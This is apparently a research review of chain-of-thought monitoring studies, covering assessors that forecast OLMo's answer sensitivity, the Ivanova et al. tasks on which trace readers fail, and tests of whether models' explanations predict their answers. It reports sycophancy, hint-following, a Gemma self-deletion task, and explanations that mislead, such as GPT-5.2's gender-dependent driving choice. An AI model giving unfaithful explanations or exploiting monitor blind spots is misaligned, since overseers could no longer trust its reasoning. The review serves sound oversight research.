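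Levy and colleagues include one baseline that uses OLMo's internals. It scores each segment by how much the final answer's tokens attend to it in the last layer, averaged over all the attention heads (the parts of the network that control which earlier tokens the model draws on). Its correlation is only 0.160. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead gives each head its own learned weight. The resulting scores were about as reliable as those from deleting text, even where plain averages were quite inaccurate. The weak baseline therefore doesn't show that OLMo's attention lacks information about which segments matter.

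### The assessor without the reasoning

As with the rerun task, the researchers trained variants of the assessor with parts missing:

| What the assessor reads | Starting weights | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, reasoning, answer, prompt again | OLMo's | 0.723 | 0.925 |
| Prompt, answer, prompt again | OLMo's | 0.714 | 0.909 |
| Prompt, reasoning, answer | OLMo's | 0.578 | 0.620 |
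| Prompt | OLMo's | 0.567 | 0.602 |
| Prompt, reasoning, answer, prompt again | Random | 0.534 | 0.553 |
| Prompt, reasoning, answer, prompt again | OLMo's, frozen, with only the head trained | 0.245 | 0.251 |

Removing the reasoning lowers the score on this task only from 0.723 to 0.714, compared with a fall from 0.568 to 0.316 on the rerun task. Levy and colleagues write that removing it hurts both tasks substantially, but on this task the drop is large only for the version that reads just the prompt, which also lacks the answer and the second copy.

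Even the drop of 0.009 may be noise, because each row is a single training run. The third and fourth rows give a rough idea of how much runs vary. The version in the third row has no second copy, so it makes its forecasts at the first copy, before it has read any reasoning. It can use the same information as the version that reads only the prompt, yet their scores differ by 0.011. The reasoning could contribute nothing or a few hundredths, and it would take several runs of each version to tell which.

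Most of the improvement from 0.567 to 0.714 must then come from the answer, the second copy of the prompt, or both. The study has no version that repeats the prompt without giving the answer, so the two effects can't be separated. Repetition alone could account for much of the improvement. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), giving models the prompt twice beat giving it once in 47 of 70 tests and lost in none. The paper attributes this to every token being able to draw on every other. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) found that repetition also helps when a fine-tuned model labels individual tokens, which is closer to what the assessor does.

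A small puzzle in the style of RuleTaker shows why an assessor may not need the model's reasoning. The prompt contains three statements: "The cat is big", "Big animals are slow" and "The dog is red". The model has to decide whether the cat is slow. If it treats anything it can't derive as false, deleting either of the first two statements changes the answer, and deleting the third doesn't. Anyone who can solve the puzzle can predict these effects without seeing a trace, provided that the model also solves it correctly, because a trace that works through the first two statements would only repeat what the solver already knows.

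The result for random weights fits this explanation. An assessor that starts from random weights beat the version without reasoning on the rerun task, but on this task it scored 0.534, below a version that starts from OLMo's weights and reads only the prompt. Working out which facts are needed to solve a problem takes some knowledge of language and logic, which a network is unlikely to learn from a few thousand labelled prompts.

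Even without the reasoning, the assessor scores 0.714 on this task, higher than GPT-5.4 and Claude, which both read the whole trace. Its lead on this task therefore isn't evidence of hidden information in the trace. Levy and colleagues present the assessor's lead on both tasks as evidence that traces contain information a naive reading misses, but that claim has to rest on the rerun results.

Traces may still contain information about sensitivity. The comparison measures only what the reasoning adds for an assessor that already has the prompt and the answer, and the trace may well contain much of the same information in another form. The reasoning may also help more on FEVEROUS, which contributes less than a fifth of the pooled segments, but Levy and colleagues don't break the ablation down by dataset. It may also help more on the prompts that the 70 percent filter removed, where different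 runs may rely on different facts.

It would also help to give the two frontier models the prompt and answer without the trace. If their scores barely changed, they were probably solving the problems themselves, and their results would show little about how well anyone can read OLMo's reasoning.

### Unfamiliar datasets

Levy and colleagues repeated their transfer test, in which an assessor trains on two datasets and then makes forecasts on the third:

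| Unseen dataset | Before further training | After further training | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.574 |
| RuleTaker | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.601 | 0.649 |
| TreeCut | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.804 | 0.775 |

This assessor keeps more of its ability than the rerun assessor, whose score dropped to 0.005 on RuleTaker. Finding the facts a problem depends on is a similar task in all three datasets, but the signs of an unstable answer may differ between them. Both untrained readers still beat this assessor on every dataset until it gets further training.

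After the extra training, the assessor beats both Claude and GPT-5.4 on every dataset, but some margins are small. It leads Claude by 0.012 on RuleTaker and GPT-5.4 by 0.020 on FEVEROUS. At the run counts estimated earlier, labelling the data for that training would take about 290,000 runs for TreeCut and 2.3 million for RuleTaker. Someone with a new kind of prompt could get nearly the same accuracy by asking a frontier model, without labelling any data.

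The assessor does better when the format is familiar. After training on the other three subsets of FEVEROUS, it scored 0.565 on the numerical claims without further training, compared with 0.463 for Claude and 0.322 for GPT-5.4.

### Predicting the effect of a hint

The researchers also adapted the sensitivity assessor to hints. OLMo receives a FEVEROUS claim with an explicit hint about the answer and produces one trace. The assessor then estimates the probability that OLMo would have given a different answer without the hint. The researchers trained two versions on the same hint data, one starting from OLMo's weights and a transferred version starting from the finished sensitivity assessor. The test used 610 traces from 122 claims, with two strong hint templates that were not in the training data.

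| Forecaster | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor, transferred | 0.800 | 0.817 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| Assessor, trained directly | 0.732 | 0.814 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.668 | 0.680 |

Claude, with no training on OLMo, came close to the transferred assessor, which was the best, and had a higher Spearman correlation than the assessor trained directly on OLMo. The study gives no confidence intervals for these scores. With 122 claims and five traces each, the standard error of a correlation this high is roughly 0.015 to 0.04, so Claude and the transferred assessor may be equally good.

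Claude also had the prompt, so even when a trace didn't mention the hint, it could check whether the answer matched.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured how well one can tell whether a suggestion influenced a model's answer just by checking whether the two match. They gave models questions along with a user's suggested answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer with the suggestion in the prompt and in at most one of four runs without it. The check had a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) of 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

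The rule gives the same verdict on all the answers that match, so it can't distinguish between them. A trace could help most in these cases, since it might show that the model had its own grounds for the answer. Levy and colleagues don't report separate scores for them.

They also don't test a hint assessor without the trace, but related work suggests one could do well. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether deleting a hint from a multiple-choice question would change its own answer. The model answered immediately, so there was no trace to read. After training, its F1 score, averaged over the "changed" and "unchanged" cases, was 87.0 out of 100, up from 44.4. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, reached 70.5. Starting from a copy of the target therefore helped in this task, even though the predictor received only text. Xiao and colleagues found no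 such advantage when they trained models to predict correctness.

### Changes that deletion doesn't test

If two bullets in a FEVEROUS prompt each establish the claim, both can get a label near 0, for the same reason that a crack can when the kettle customer mentions it twice. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes this as a structural failure of methods that score each piece of context by its separate effect.

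*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) shows how common the problem can be in classifiers that answer questions about a document without writing any reasoning. The paper tested them on 3,279 questions for which people had marked the relevant passages. On questions where deleting one marked passage lowered the probability of the model's answer by at least 5 percentage points, ranking passages by the effect of deleting them put a marked passage first almost as often as the paper's own method did. On the other questions, which included those with duplicate evidence and those the model could answer without the document, it did so less often than the paper's method by 20 to 42 points, depending on the model and the type of question.

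Cheng and colleagues trained their probe only on single deletions, so a predictor can learn more than its labels directly measure. The sensitivity assessor might do the same with duplicate evidence, but its test labels also come from single deletions, so a high score for a redundant bullet would count as an error. The two studies also have different aims. Cheng and colleagues look for passages relevant to the question, and a relevant passage may have no influence on a model that already knows the answer.

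Deleting parts in pairs would expose simple cases of redundancy, but a puzzle with 145 statements has 10,440 pairs, which would take over 100,000 runs at 10 runs each. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the effect of deleting each part on its own, but not the effects of deleting pairs. If the model meets a stability condition, the number of model evaluations this method needs doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

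*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) scores parts of the prompt and the reasoning by how much removing them changes the probability of later text. One version of the method also removes random pairs of parts, using as many pairs as there are parts. With 100 parts, that covers about 2 percent of the possible pairs. The method then fits an additive model, in which the effects of different parts add up. Suppose an answer survives the loss of either of two bullets but not both. Fitted to all four combinations of keeping and removing the bullets, an additive model gives each bullet an effect of 0.5. This is better than the 0 found by removing one bullet at a time, but the model wrongly predicts that losing one bullet would do half the damage of losing both.

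Changing a fact can also have a different effect from deleting it. In the kettle message, deleting "I bought this kettle three weeks ago" leaves the date open, and the model might give the customer the benefit of the doubt. Changing "three" to "five" puts the purchase outside the thirty-day limit. So a low score for that sentence would not mean the date is unimportant. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tests this kind of change on problems about which points in a network can be reached from others. It makes a minimal edit that switches the correct answer, then checks whether the model's answer switches too.

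Deleting parts of a prompt also doesn't show what happens when someone adds text. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) placed irrelevant material before maths problems and found that models wrote shorter reasoning. In Qwen3-32B's traces, the only reference to the added text was a brief remark that it was irrelevant, so a reader would reasonably assume that the text had made no difference.

Another gap is that Levy and colleagues always use the original wording of the parts of the prompt they leave in, so their assessor might learn how much a refund depends on "I have shopped with you for years" without learning whether "I'm a regular here" would work as well. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* does test whether the ranking of a prompt's parts stays the same when the prompt is paraphrased.

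## Nine prediction tasks that defeat a reader of the trace

Levy and colleagues compared trained assessors with untrained readers on two kinds of forecast. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues make a similar comparison on nine prediction tasks, released in March 2026 in the post *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*. They looked for tasks on which a language model does poorly when it simply reads the trace. The results show which forecasts are hard for a reader and whether a classifier trained on examples does better, but they can't show how often readers fail in general because the tasks were selected for difficulty.

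### The tasks and the methods

| Task | What has to be predicted | Where the correct value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping soon | Whether the model will end its reasoning within 100 tokens | 50 continuations from that point |
| Self-deletion | Whether the model will use a shutdown command in its next reply | 30 continuations |
| Follow-up answer | Whether a trace raises or lowers the confidence the model reports afterwards | 100 ordinary runs and 15 that reuse the trace |
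| User preference | Whether the model agreed with the user because of the user's stated opinion | 50 runs with the opinion and 50 without |
| Professor hint | Whether the model gave an answer because a professor favoured it | 50 runs with the hint and 50 without |
| Atypical answer | Whether the model rarely gives this answer to this question | 200 runs |
| Atypical length | Whether the trace is long or short for its prompt | 200 runs |
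| Answer entropy | How undecided the model is at a given sentence | Answer probabilities when forced to answer there |
| Compression | Which sentences to keep so that the model's behaviour changes least | Token probabilities with and without the other sentences |

The traces come from Qwen3-32B, except in the self-deletion task, which uses replies from Gemma 3 27B, a model that doesn't write separate reasoning.

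The reader is GPT-5.2. It gets a description of the task, sometimes with a few labelled examples (the few-shot version), and gives either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 100. The comparison methods are three kinds of probe and a word-frequency classifier, all trained on labelled traces. The linear probe mainly uses the activations at the last token, while the attention probe learns which tokens of the whole trace to weight most. The SAE probe first passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks them down into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

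The word-frequency classifier uses TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its standard form, the weight of a word w in a trace d is

tfidf(w, d) = (number of times w occurs in d) × ln(N / n_w)

where N is the number of traces and n_w is the number that contain w. Suppose there are 1,000 traces. If "wait" appears in 900 of them, each use of it counts for only 0.11. If "snitch" appears in 10, each use counts for 4.6. A logistic regression then learns how strongly each word points towards "yes" or "no" and adds up the evidence. It takes no account of what the sentences mean.

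Each method has an in-distribution test, on new examples of the kind it trained on, and an out-of-distribution test. For most tasks, the out-of-distribution test uses a different kind of question. For stopping soon and self-deletion, Ivanova and colleagues keep the same test set of maths and logic puzzles and change the training data instead. For the out-of-distribution test, the methods train on chemistry questions, ethical dilemmas, reading comprehension and assorted reasoning problems.

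### Taking away length and correctness

In the stopping task, the researchers balanced the "yes" and "no" cases by length and also within each prompt, so that the two counts differ by at most one. A method therefore gains nothing by recognising prompts on which Qwen tends to stop early. In the self-deletion task, they matched cases by the number of turns in the conversation and the length of Gemma's latest reply. For atypical length, they paired each trace that was long for its prompt with a trace of similar word count that was short for its own prompt. The word counts in a pair differ by about 2.4 percent on average.

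The more damaging shortcut in the hint task was judging whether the answer was correct. In an early version, the professor could favour a wrong answer, and monitors reached an AUC above 0.96. GPT-5.2 could often tell that Qwen's answer was wrong, and a wrong answer that matched the hint was a strong sign that Qwen had followed it. The published hint experiments described earlier have the same weakness, since nearly all of them use hints that point to wrong answers. In the final version, the professor always favours the correct answer, so a model gives the same answer whether it follows the hint or solves the problem.

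The atypical-answer task avoids the problem by using mostly moral dilemmas, which have no correct answer. GPT-5.2 might still have predicted Qwen's answers from its own, so the researchers gave it each dilemma 50 times. Its answers did not closely match the ones Qwen usually gave.

### Whether the model is about to stop

In one of the post's examples, Qwen gets 16 as the answer to a problem about ice-cream flavours, then checks it 13 times without changing it. Each check ends with a sentence that sounds final. The stopping task is made up of moments like these. Every partial trace in the test ends just before Qwen states an answer, and the researchers chose the least obvious "yes" cases.

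A case counts as "yes" if Qwen ended its reasoning 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 of 50 continuations, and as "no" if it kept going for more than 200 tokens in at least 45. The researchers discarded all other cases. This makes the labels very reliable, but the test leaves out moments when Qwen might go either way.

All three probes had AUCs above 0.90 out of distribution. GPT-5.2's scores had an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.62, even with cutoffs and examples drawn from maths puzzles. When these came from the other domains, GPT-5.2 predicted in 93 percent of cases that Qwen would stop, and when it had to answer yes or no, it said yes 97 to 100 percent of the time. The correct answer is "no" in half the cases, so a reader that says "yes" 93 percent of the time can get at most 14 percent of the "no" cases right. Its g-mean squared therefore can't exceed 0.14, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip.

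The test has only 58 partial traces. If they are independent, the standard error is about 0.04 for an AUC of 0.9 and 0.07 for one of 0.6. The gap between the probes and GPT-5.2 is too large to be due to chance, but GPT-5.2's AUC of 0.6 may be no better than guessing.

The probes use activations, which are a rival source of evidence and need separate treatment. But the TF-IDF classifier used only the text, and it also beat GPT-5.2 by a wide margin. This is the testbed's clearest case of a trace that misleads a reader but still contains information. As with the rerun assessor, some of the lead may come from familiarity with the target, because the classifier trained on 46,160 partial traces by Qwen, while GPT-5.2 had a few examples at most.

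The forecast is also limited to how this run will continue from the text so far. A rerun on the ice-cream problem might need two checks or twenty.

### How undecided the model is

For the entropy task, the researchers interrupt Qwen after a sentence, add "So, the answer is:" and record the probabilities it gives to the answer options. The entropy of those probabilities is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

With four options, entropy runs from 0, when one option has all the probability, to ln 4, or about 1.39, when all four are equally likely. Probabilities of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent give 0.17. Entropy often falls, rises when the model reconsiders, and falls again, so it has almost no correlation with position in the trace (−0.09).

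The score is R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values. A method that always predicts the average gets 0. The out-of-distribution column gives the median over four datasets:

| Method | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.42 | −0.88 |
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 0.25 | −1.64 |
| GPT-5.2, a few examples | 0.24 | −2.28 |

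Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the probe may still detect something about confidence but map it to the wrong scale. The average entropy is 0.45 on a set of logic problems and 0.03 on reading-comprehension questions, where Qwen's confidence in its answer is nearly always high. On data like the reading-comprehension set, a small shift in the predictions is enough to ruin R². Suppose the true entropies have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a probe ranks them perfectly but puts each one 0.2 too high. Its mean squared error is 0.04 and the variance is 0.01, so R² is 1 − 0.04/0.01 = −3.

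Unlike R², a rank correlation would show whether the entropy probe has also lost its ability to rank examples, as the rerun assessor did on RuleTaker.

The in-distribution figures are also less certain than you might expect from 2,919 test cases, because those cases come from only 10 questions. The target depends partly on how the researchers interrupt the model. When they tried five interrupting phrases on five questions, the rank correlation between entropies averaged 0.62 across pairs of phrases.

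### Usual and unusual answers

The atypical-answer task comes closest to testing rerun consistency. When asked whether to report a younger sibling for shoplifting, Qwen says yes in 77 percent of runs and favors loyalty in the other 23 percent. The method must classify the answer in a single trace as the common one or the rare one.

The researchers kept questions that had at least 200 runs and whose rarer answer appeared in 10 to 33 percent of them. For each question, they took 15 runs with each answer, matched by length. The in-distribution test has 1,590 runs from 53 questions, and the out-of-distribution test has 660 runs from 22 questions about everyday physical tasks from the PIQA dataset.

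Nearly every method scored close to chance. TF-IDF was the most stable, with a g-mean squared of 0.246 in distribution and 0.241 out of distribution. Both scores are slightly below the 0.25 for guessing, so it had no advantage over chance to lose. A classifier that used how Qwen's entropy changed over the trace also scored about 0.25. GPT-5.2 did better than the probes on familiar questions, where the best score was about 0.51.

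Even a score of 0.51 doesn't require insight into the particular run. A trace normally makes its own conclusion clear, so a reader who sorts runs by guessing which answer Qwen usually gives to a question will get all 30 of that question's runs right or all 30 wrong. If the guess is right for a fraction q of the questions, the true positive rate and the true negative rate both equal q, and the g-mean squared is q². A score of 0.51 therefore corresponds to guessing the usual answer correctly for about 71 percent of questions.

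Ivanova and colleagues aren't sure that the task can be solved. They suggest that the differences between common and rare reasoning may be too subtle for their methods, or that a single trace and its activations may contain no information about how the run compares with others. The results fit both possibilities, so the near-chance scores don't show that the information is absent.

### Unstable questions and unusual runs

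These results are compatible with the rerun assessor's success because the two studies cover different tasks. Someone can know that a question gets varying answers without knowing whether a particular run gave the usual one.

Suppose half of the shop's refund requests are clear-cut, and the model always answers "refund" to these. The other half are like the kettle request, which the model refunds 80 percent of the time and refuses 20 percent of the time. A forecaster learns only to tell the two kinds of request apart. For the second kind, its best single forecast is the average consistency, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

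| Request | Answer in this run | Share of all runs | True rerun consistency | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut | Refund | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Like the kettle | Refund | 40% | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Like the kettle | Refuse | 10% | 0.2 | 0.68 |

Across all runs, the forecasts have a Pearson correlation of 0.69 with the true values, slightly above the 0.667 that Levy and colleagues report for their assessor. But for a given kettle request, the forecaster makes the same forecast whether the run ends in a refund, which would probably recur, or a refusal, which probably wouldn't. On a test like the atypical-answer task, with equal numbers of common and rare answers to each question, its AUC would be exactly 0.5.

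The correlations in the rerun study combine runs from many prompts, so they don't show how much of the assessor's success is of this kind. Adding the trace improved its forecasts a great deal, but a hesitant trace may show either that Qwen or OLMo tends to waver on that question or that this particular run was unusual. Correlations computed separately within each prompt would distinguish these explanations.

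Different users need different kinds of forecast. A shop that wants to send unstable decisions to a human only needs to recognise kettle-like requests, which the forecaster in the table would do perfectly. A customer whose refund the model refused wants to know whether that refusal was a fluke, and the same forecaster can't determine that.

### Agreeing with the user

In the user-preference task, Qwen reads a story from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and judges whether the author was in the wrong. In half the runs, the prompt includes the user's opinion, such as "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The method is given one trace from a run with the opinion and must determine whether Qwen agreed because of it.

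The labels depend on the switch rate, which is how much more often Qwen gives the suggested answer when the user states the opinion. A run counts as sycophantic if it gives the suggested answer, the story's switch rate is above 30 percentage points, and Qwen gives that answer less than 15 percent of the time when the user doesn't state the opinion. A run counts as non-sycophantic if the switch rate is below 5 points and the run gives Qwen's usual answer.

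On new stories, the linear probe had a g-mean squared of 0.809 and GPT-5.2 with a few examples had 0.825. The researchers then applied the same methods to a task where Qwen judges whether Reddit comments are sarcastic after the user offers an opinion. The probes and GPT-5.2 fell to chance. TF-IDF declined the least, so some of the verbal signs of sycophancy may carry over between tasks. The AUCs fell less than the g-mean squared, which suggests the cutoffs suited moral stories but not sarcasm.

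For a given suggestion, each story supplies only sycophantic or only non-sycophantic runs. A method can therefore succeed by recognising stories on which suggestions easily change Qwen's answer, without finding anything in the trace that distinguishes deferring to a suggestion from agreeing with it. Ivanova and colleagues raise a similar concern, that Qwen may be so unsure about some stories that any suggestion changes its answer. They found that entropy was generally higher in the sycophantic runs, and entropy alone gave an AUC of 0.83 on the sarcasm data, about as good as their best methods.

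For example, suppose the user's opinion always multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by 7. If Qwen would give that answer to a story 14 percent of the time without the opinion, the rate rises to 53 percent with it, and those runs count as sycophantic. If the rate for another story starts at 0.5 percent, it rises to only 3.4 percent, and those runs count as non-sycophantic. The labels differ only because Qwen was less certain about the first story.

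This is a flaw in the data for someone trying to detect sycophancy as a distinct way of reasoning. It matters much less to someone who only wants to predict what the model would answer without the opinion, because an uncertain model is more likely to change its answer. Measuring entropy requires access to the target model's probabilities, so someone reading only the text has to estimate it from signs of hesitation.

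The same calculation shows some noise in the labels. Of the 53 percent of runs that give the suggested answer, about a quarter would have given it anyway, so their traces may show no sign of the user's influence. The researchers adjust the true positive rate to allow for these cases. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced both the idea for the task and this adjustment.

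### Following a professor

The professor task has the same structure, but the opinion comes from a Stanford professor. These are the adjusted g-mean squared scores for three of the methods:

| Method | In distribution | Out of distribution (PIQA) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| TF-IDF | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

GPT-5.2 also scored 0.77 with a few examples, and the linear and SAE probes scored 0.66 and 0.63 in distribution. So readers do best on familiar questions, and the attention probe does best on unfamiliar ones. The probe's rise from 0.60 to 0.67 doesn't show that it predicts better on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, because the 1,196 runs in the PIQA set come from only 20 questions, and a different 20 could easily move the score by more than 0.07. GPT-5.2's fall of 0.31 is harder to explain by the choice of questions, though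 part of it may come from the questions being easier or harder to read.

Here too, recognising the kind of question could help a great deal in predicting whether the hint mattered. Among the multiple-choice questions the researchers considered, the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by an average of 58 percentage points on medical exam questions and 41 on graduate-level science, but by only 2 points on MMLU and not at all on school science.

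It is unclear which questions the in-distribution scores cover, because the post describes them in one place as maths, science and medical questions and in another as mostly moral dilemmas. This matters because a dilemma has no correct answer for the professor to favour, so the control for correctness would apply only to questions that have one.

### The other four tasks

In the self-deletion task, Gemma's prompt includes permission to use a shutdown command if it gets frustrated, and the user keeps rejecting its answers as wrong. After enough turns, Gemma often issues the command. The linear and SAE probes had the best g-mean squared on the 100 test cases, but GPT-5.2's scores had a similar AUC, so most of the difference in g-mean squared came from the cutoffs.

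In the follow-up task, a method must predict how a trace affects the confidence, from 1 to 10, that Qwen reports in the next turn. Qwen's average rating was 9.67 after one trace about confessing to a teacher and 6.87 after another that reached the same decision more hesitantly. No method scored above 0.48, and on maths puzzles all were near chance. When Qwen gives the rating, it can see its earlier reply but not its earlier reasoning, so a method has to predict what reply the trace would lead to and how that reply would affect the rating.

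GPT-5.2 did relatively well at judging whether a trace was long or short for its prompt, beating every classifier except the attention probe. Like the atypical-answer task, this is a comparison within one prompt, but a language model can estimate how much reasoning a problem should need. It has no such baseline for guessing how often Qwen sides with a shoplifter's sibling.

In the compression task, each method chooses a few early sentences to keep along with the last five. None chose well, and dropping the wrong sentence could change the outcome about as much as dropping nearly all the early reasoning.

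### One reader, moving cutoffs and few questions

The researchers tried only GPT-5.2, at medium reasoning effort and with several versions of the prompt. They say that another language model, or a combination of models, might solve the tasks. A later version of the work, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, optimises the prompts for frontier models and adds human reviewers. The models and the reviewers still often do no better than chance, so poor prompting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

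Cutoffs are a more serious problem for comparing methods. The researchers chose each probe's settings and cutoff on validation data, then froze them. In the self-deletion task, they chose among 99 possible cutoffs using 32 examples, or 52 examples for the out-of-distribution version. A cutoff chosen from so few examples may be poor even for new data of the same kind.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions in words about another model's activations, which it takes as input. On a yes-or-no test of sycophancy, the original oracle was right only 50 percent of the time but had an AUC of 0.83. It tended to answer "no" in every case, but the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" still helped separate the cases where "yes" was correct from those where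 "no" was. A better cutoff would help GPT-5.2 only a little on the stopping task, because its AUC is low as well.

Averages across the testbed deserve less weight than results on single tasks. The trained classifiers beat GPT-5.2 on average out of distribution, but that average covers only seven tasks, and much of the difference comes from their large lead on stopping soon and self-deletion. On the follow-up task, the probes' and TF-IDF's scores fell to nearly zero on maths puzzles, while GPT-5.2's fell less. A method trained on one kind of question can do worse than a reader with no training, as the rerun assessor did on FEVEROUS.

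The selection of tasks also limits what we can conclude from the comparison about ordinary monitoring. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that most of the tasks don't resemble realistic deployments, largely because language models already monitor those well. In tests by Guan and colleagues, for example, a monitor that had only the chain of thought did much better than one that had only the model's actions and final answers.

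### Later attempts

No single approach has since been best overall. In *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a narrow classifier does best on some tasks, a language-model monitor on others, and an agent with interpretability tools on others. The paper also combines all the methods, choosing the combination on in-distribution data and scoring it out of distribution. This ensemble beats the human reviewers on six of seven tasks. The reviewers were often at chance, so beating them is a modest standard, but the result does suggest that the methods pick up partly different signals.

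Bauer and colleagues trained activation oracles directly on the testbed's tasks. The oracles consistently matched linear probes but never clearly outperformed them, even though an oracle is a full language model and a linear probe is little more than a weighted sum.

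## Testing whether a model's explanation helps others predict it

Ivanova and colleagues chose tasks on which reading a trace fails, but other researchers start from ordinary questions. They show a simulator how a model answered one question, then test whether the model's explanation helps the simulator predict the model's answer to a similar question. On average, the explanation helps moderately, with many exceptions. Most of these experiments use the explanation a model writes for its user. In the largest experiment, reasoning traces helped less than these explanations did.

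### Eagles and penguins

Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. Anyone who accepts the explanation will expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled people about the model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to test explanations for what it calls counterfactual simulatability, or how well an explanation lets people infer the model's answers to other questions.

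Language models generated the follow-up questions, and people decided which answer, if any, each explanation implied. Precision is the share of those implied answers that the model gave. Precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. In one failure, GPT-4's explanation was that a BLT is hard to find in Casablanca because people in a mostly Muslim country seldom eat pork, but its next answer was that pork belly was not hard to find there.

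Chain of thought, written before the answer, was no more precise than an explanation written afterwards. Precision was also almost uncorrelated (about 0.02) with how convincing people found the explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result in a task where models edit a text to change their own decision. When the models were guided by rationales, their edits were smaller and agreed better with human judgement, but changed the decision less often.

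Chen and colleagues considered a precision of 80 percent low. That figure is hard to interpret because they didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without the explanations. The models got about 76 percent of the original questions right, so someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the model would answer correctly might have done nearly as well.

### Predictions with and without the explanation

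*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison. It tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets, each with two possible answers. In six, the models predicted heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee would soon leave, whether someone earned over $50,000 in 1994 and whether a bank customer would open a deposit. In the seventh, Moral Machines, they chose which people a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit.

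The test uses 7,000 pairs of questions about similar cases. The model answers the first question in each pair and explains its answer. In the six datasets of personal profiles, the second question comes from the same data as the first and differs in at most two features, such as an employee's education and years at the company. Five language models act as simulators. Each predicts the model's answer to the second question twice, once from the first question and answer alone and once with the explanation as well. The researchers compare both predictions with the model's answer to the second question in a separate run.

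If the simulators' accuracy is A₀ without the explanation and A₁ with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Suppose an explanation raises the simulators' accuracy from 0.75 to 0.82. That removes 7 of the 25 errors in every 100 predictions, so the gain is 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the simulators did worse with the explanation than without it.

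| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five simulators wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

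On average, every model's explanations helped others predict it, with gains from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. Very small models had the least helpful explanations, but beyond a few billion parameters, size made no consistent difference. Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain.

How much explanations help also depends on the simulator. They raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a simulator from 65.0 to 76.9 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4 to 84.2 percent, so Gemini predicted better without explanations than Qwen did with them. Gemini's normalized gain was also smaller, at about 23 percent compared with 34 percent for Qwen. None of the five simulators was a frontier model, and a stronger one might gain even less from explanations.

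Part of the improvement comes from correcting the simulators' tendency to predict that a slight difference between two cases would change the model's answer. When the answer had stayed the same, the three weaker simulators wrongly predicted a change 30 to 39 percent of the time without the explanation and 15 to 20 percent of the time with it. It would help to know how accurate a simulator would be if it always predicted no change. If a model kept its answer on 80 percent of pairs, that rule would be about as accurate as simulators given the explanations.

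### Explanations that mislead every simulator

The average gain across all models was 42.8 percent on the diabetes questions but only 6.0 percent on the driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all the Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's gain was −30 percent, as it would be if prediction accuracy fell from 70 to 61 percent.

For example, in one dilemma a car can either continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that a car should generally keep to its path and not swerve into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the four men on the crossing. Its stated principle doesn't depend on gender, so a simulator that trusted the explanation would have predicted that it would continue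 again. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

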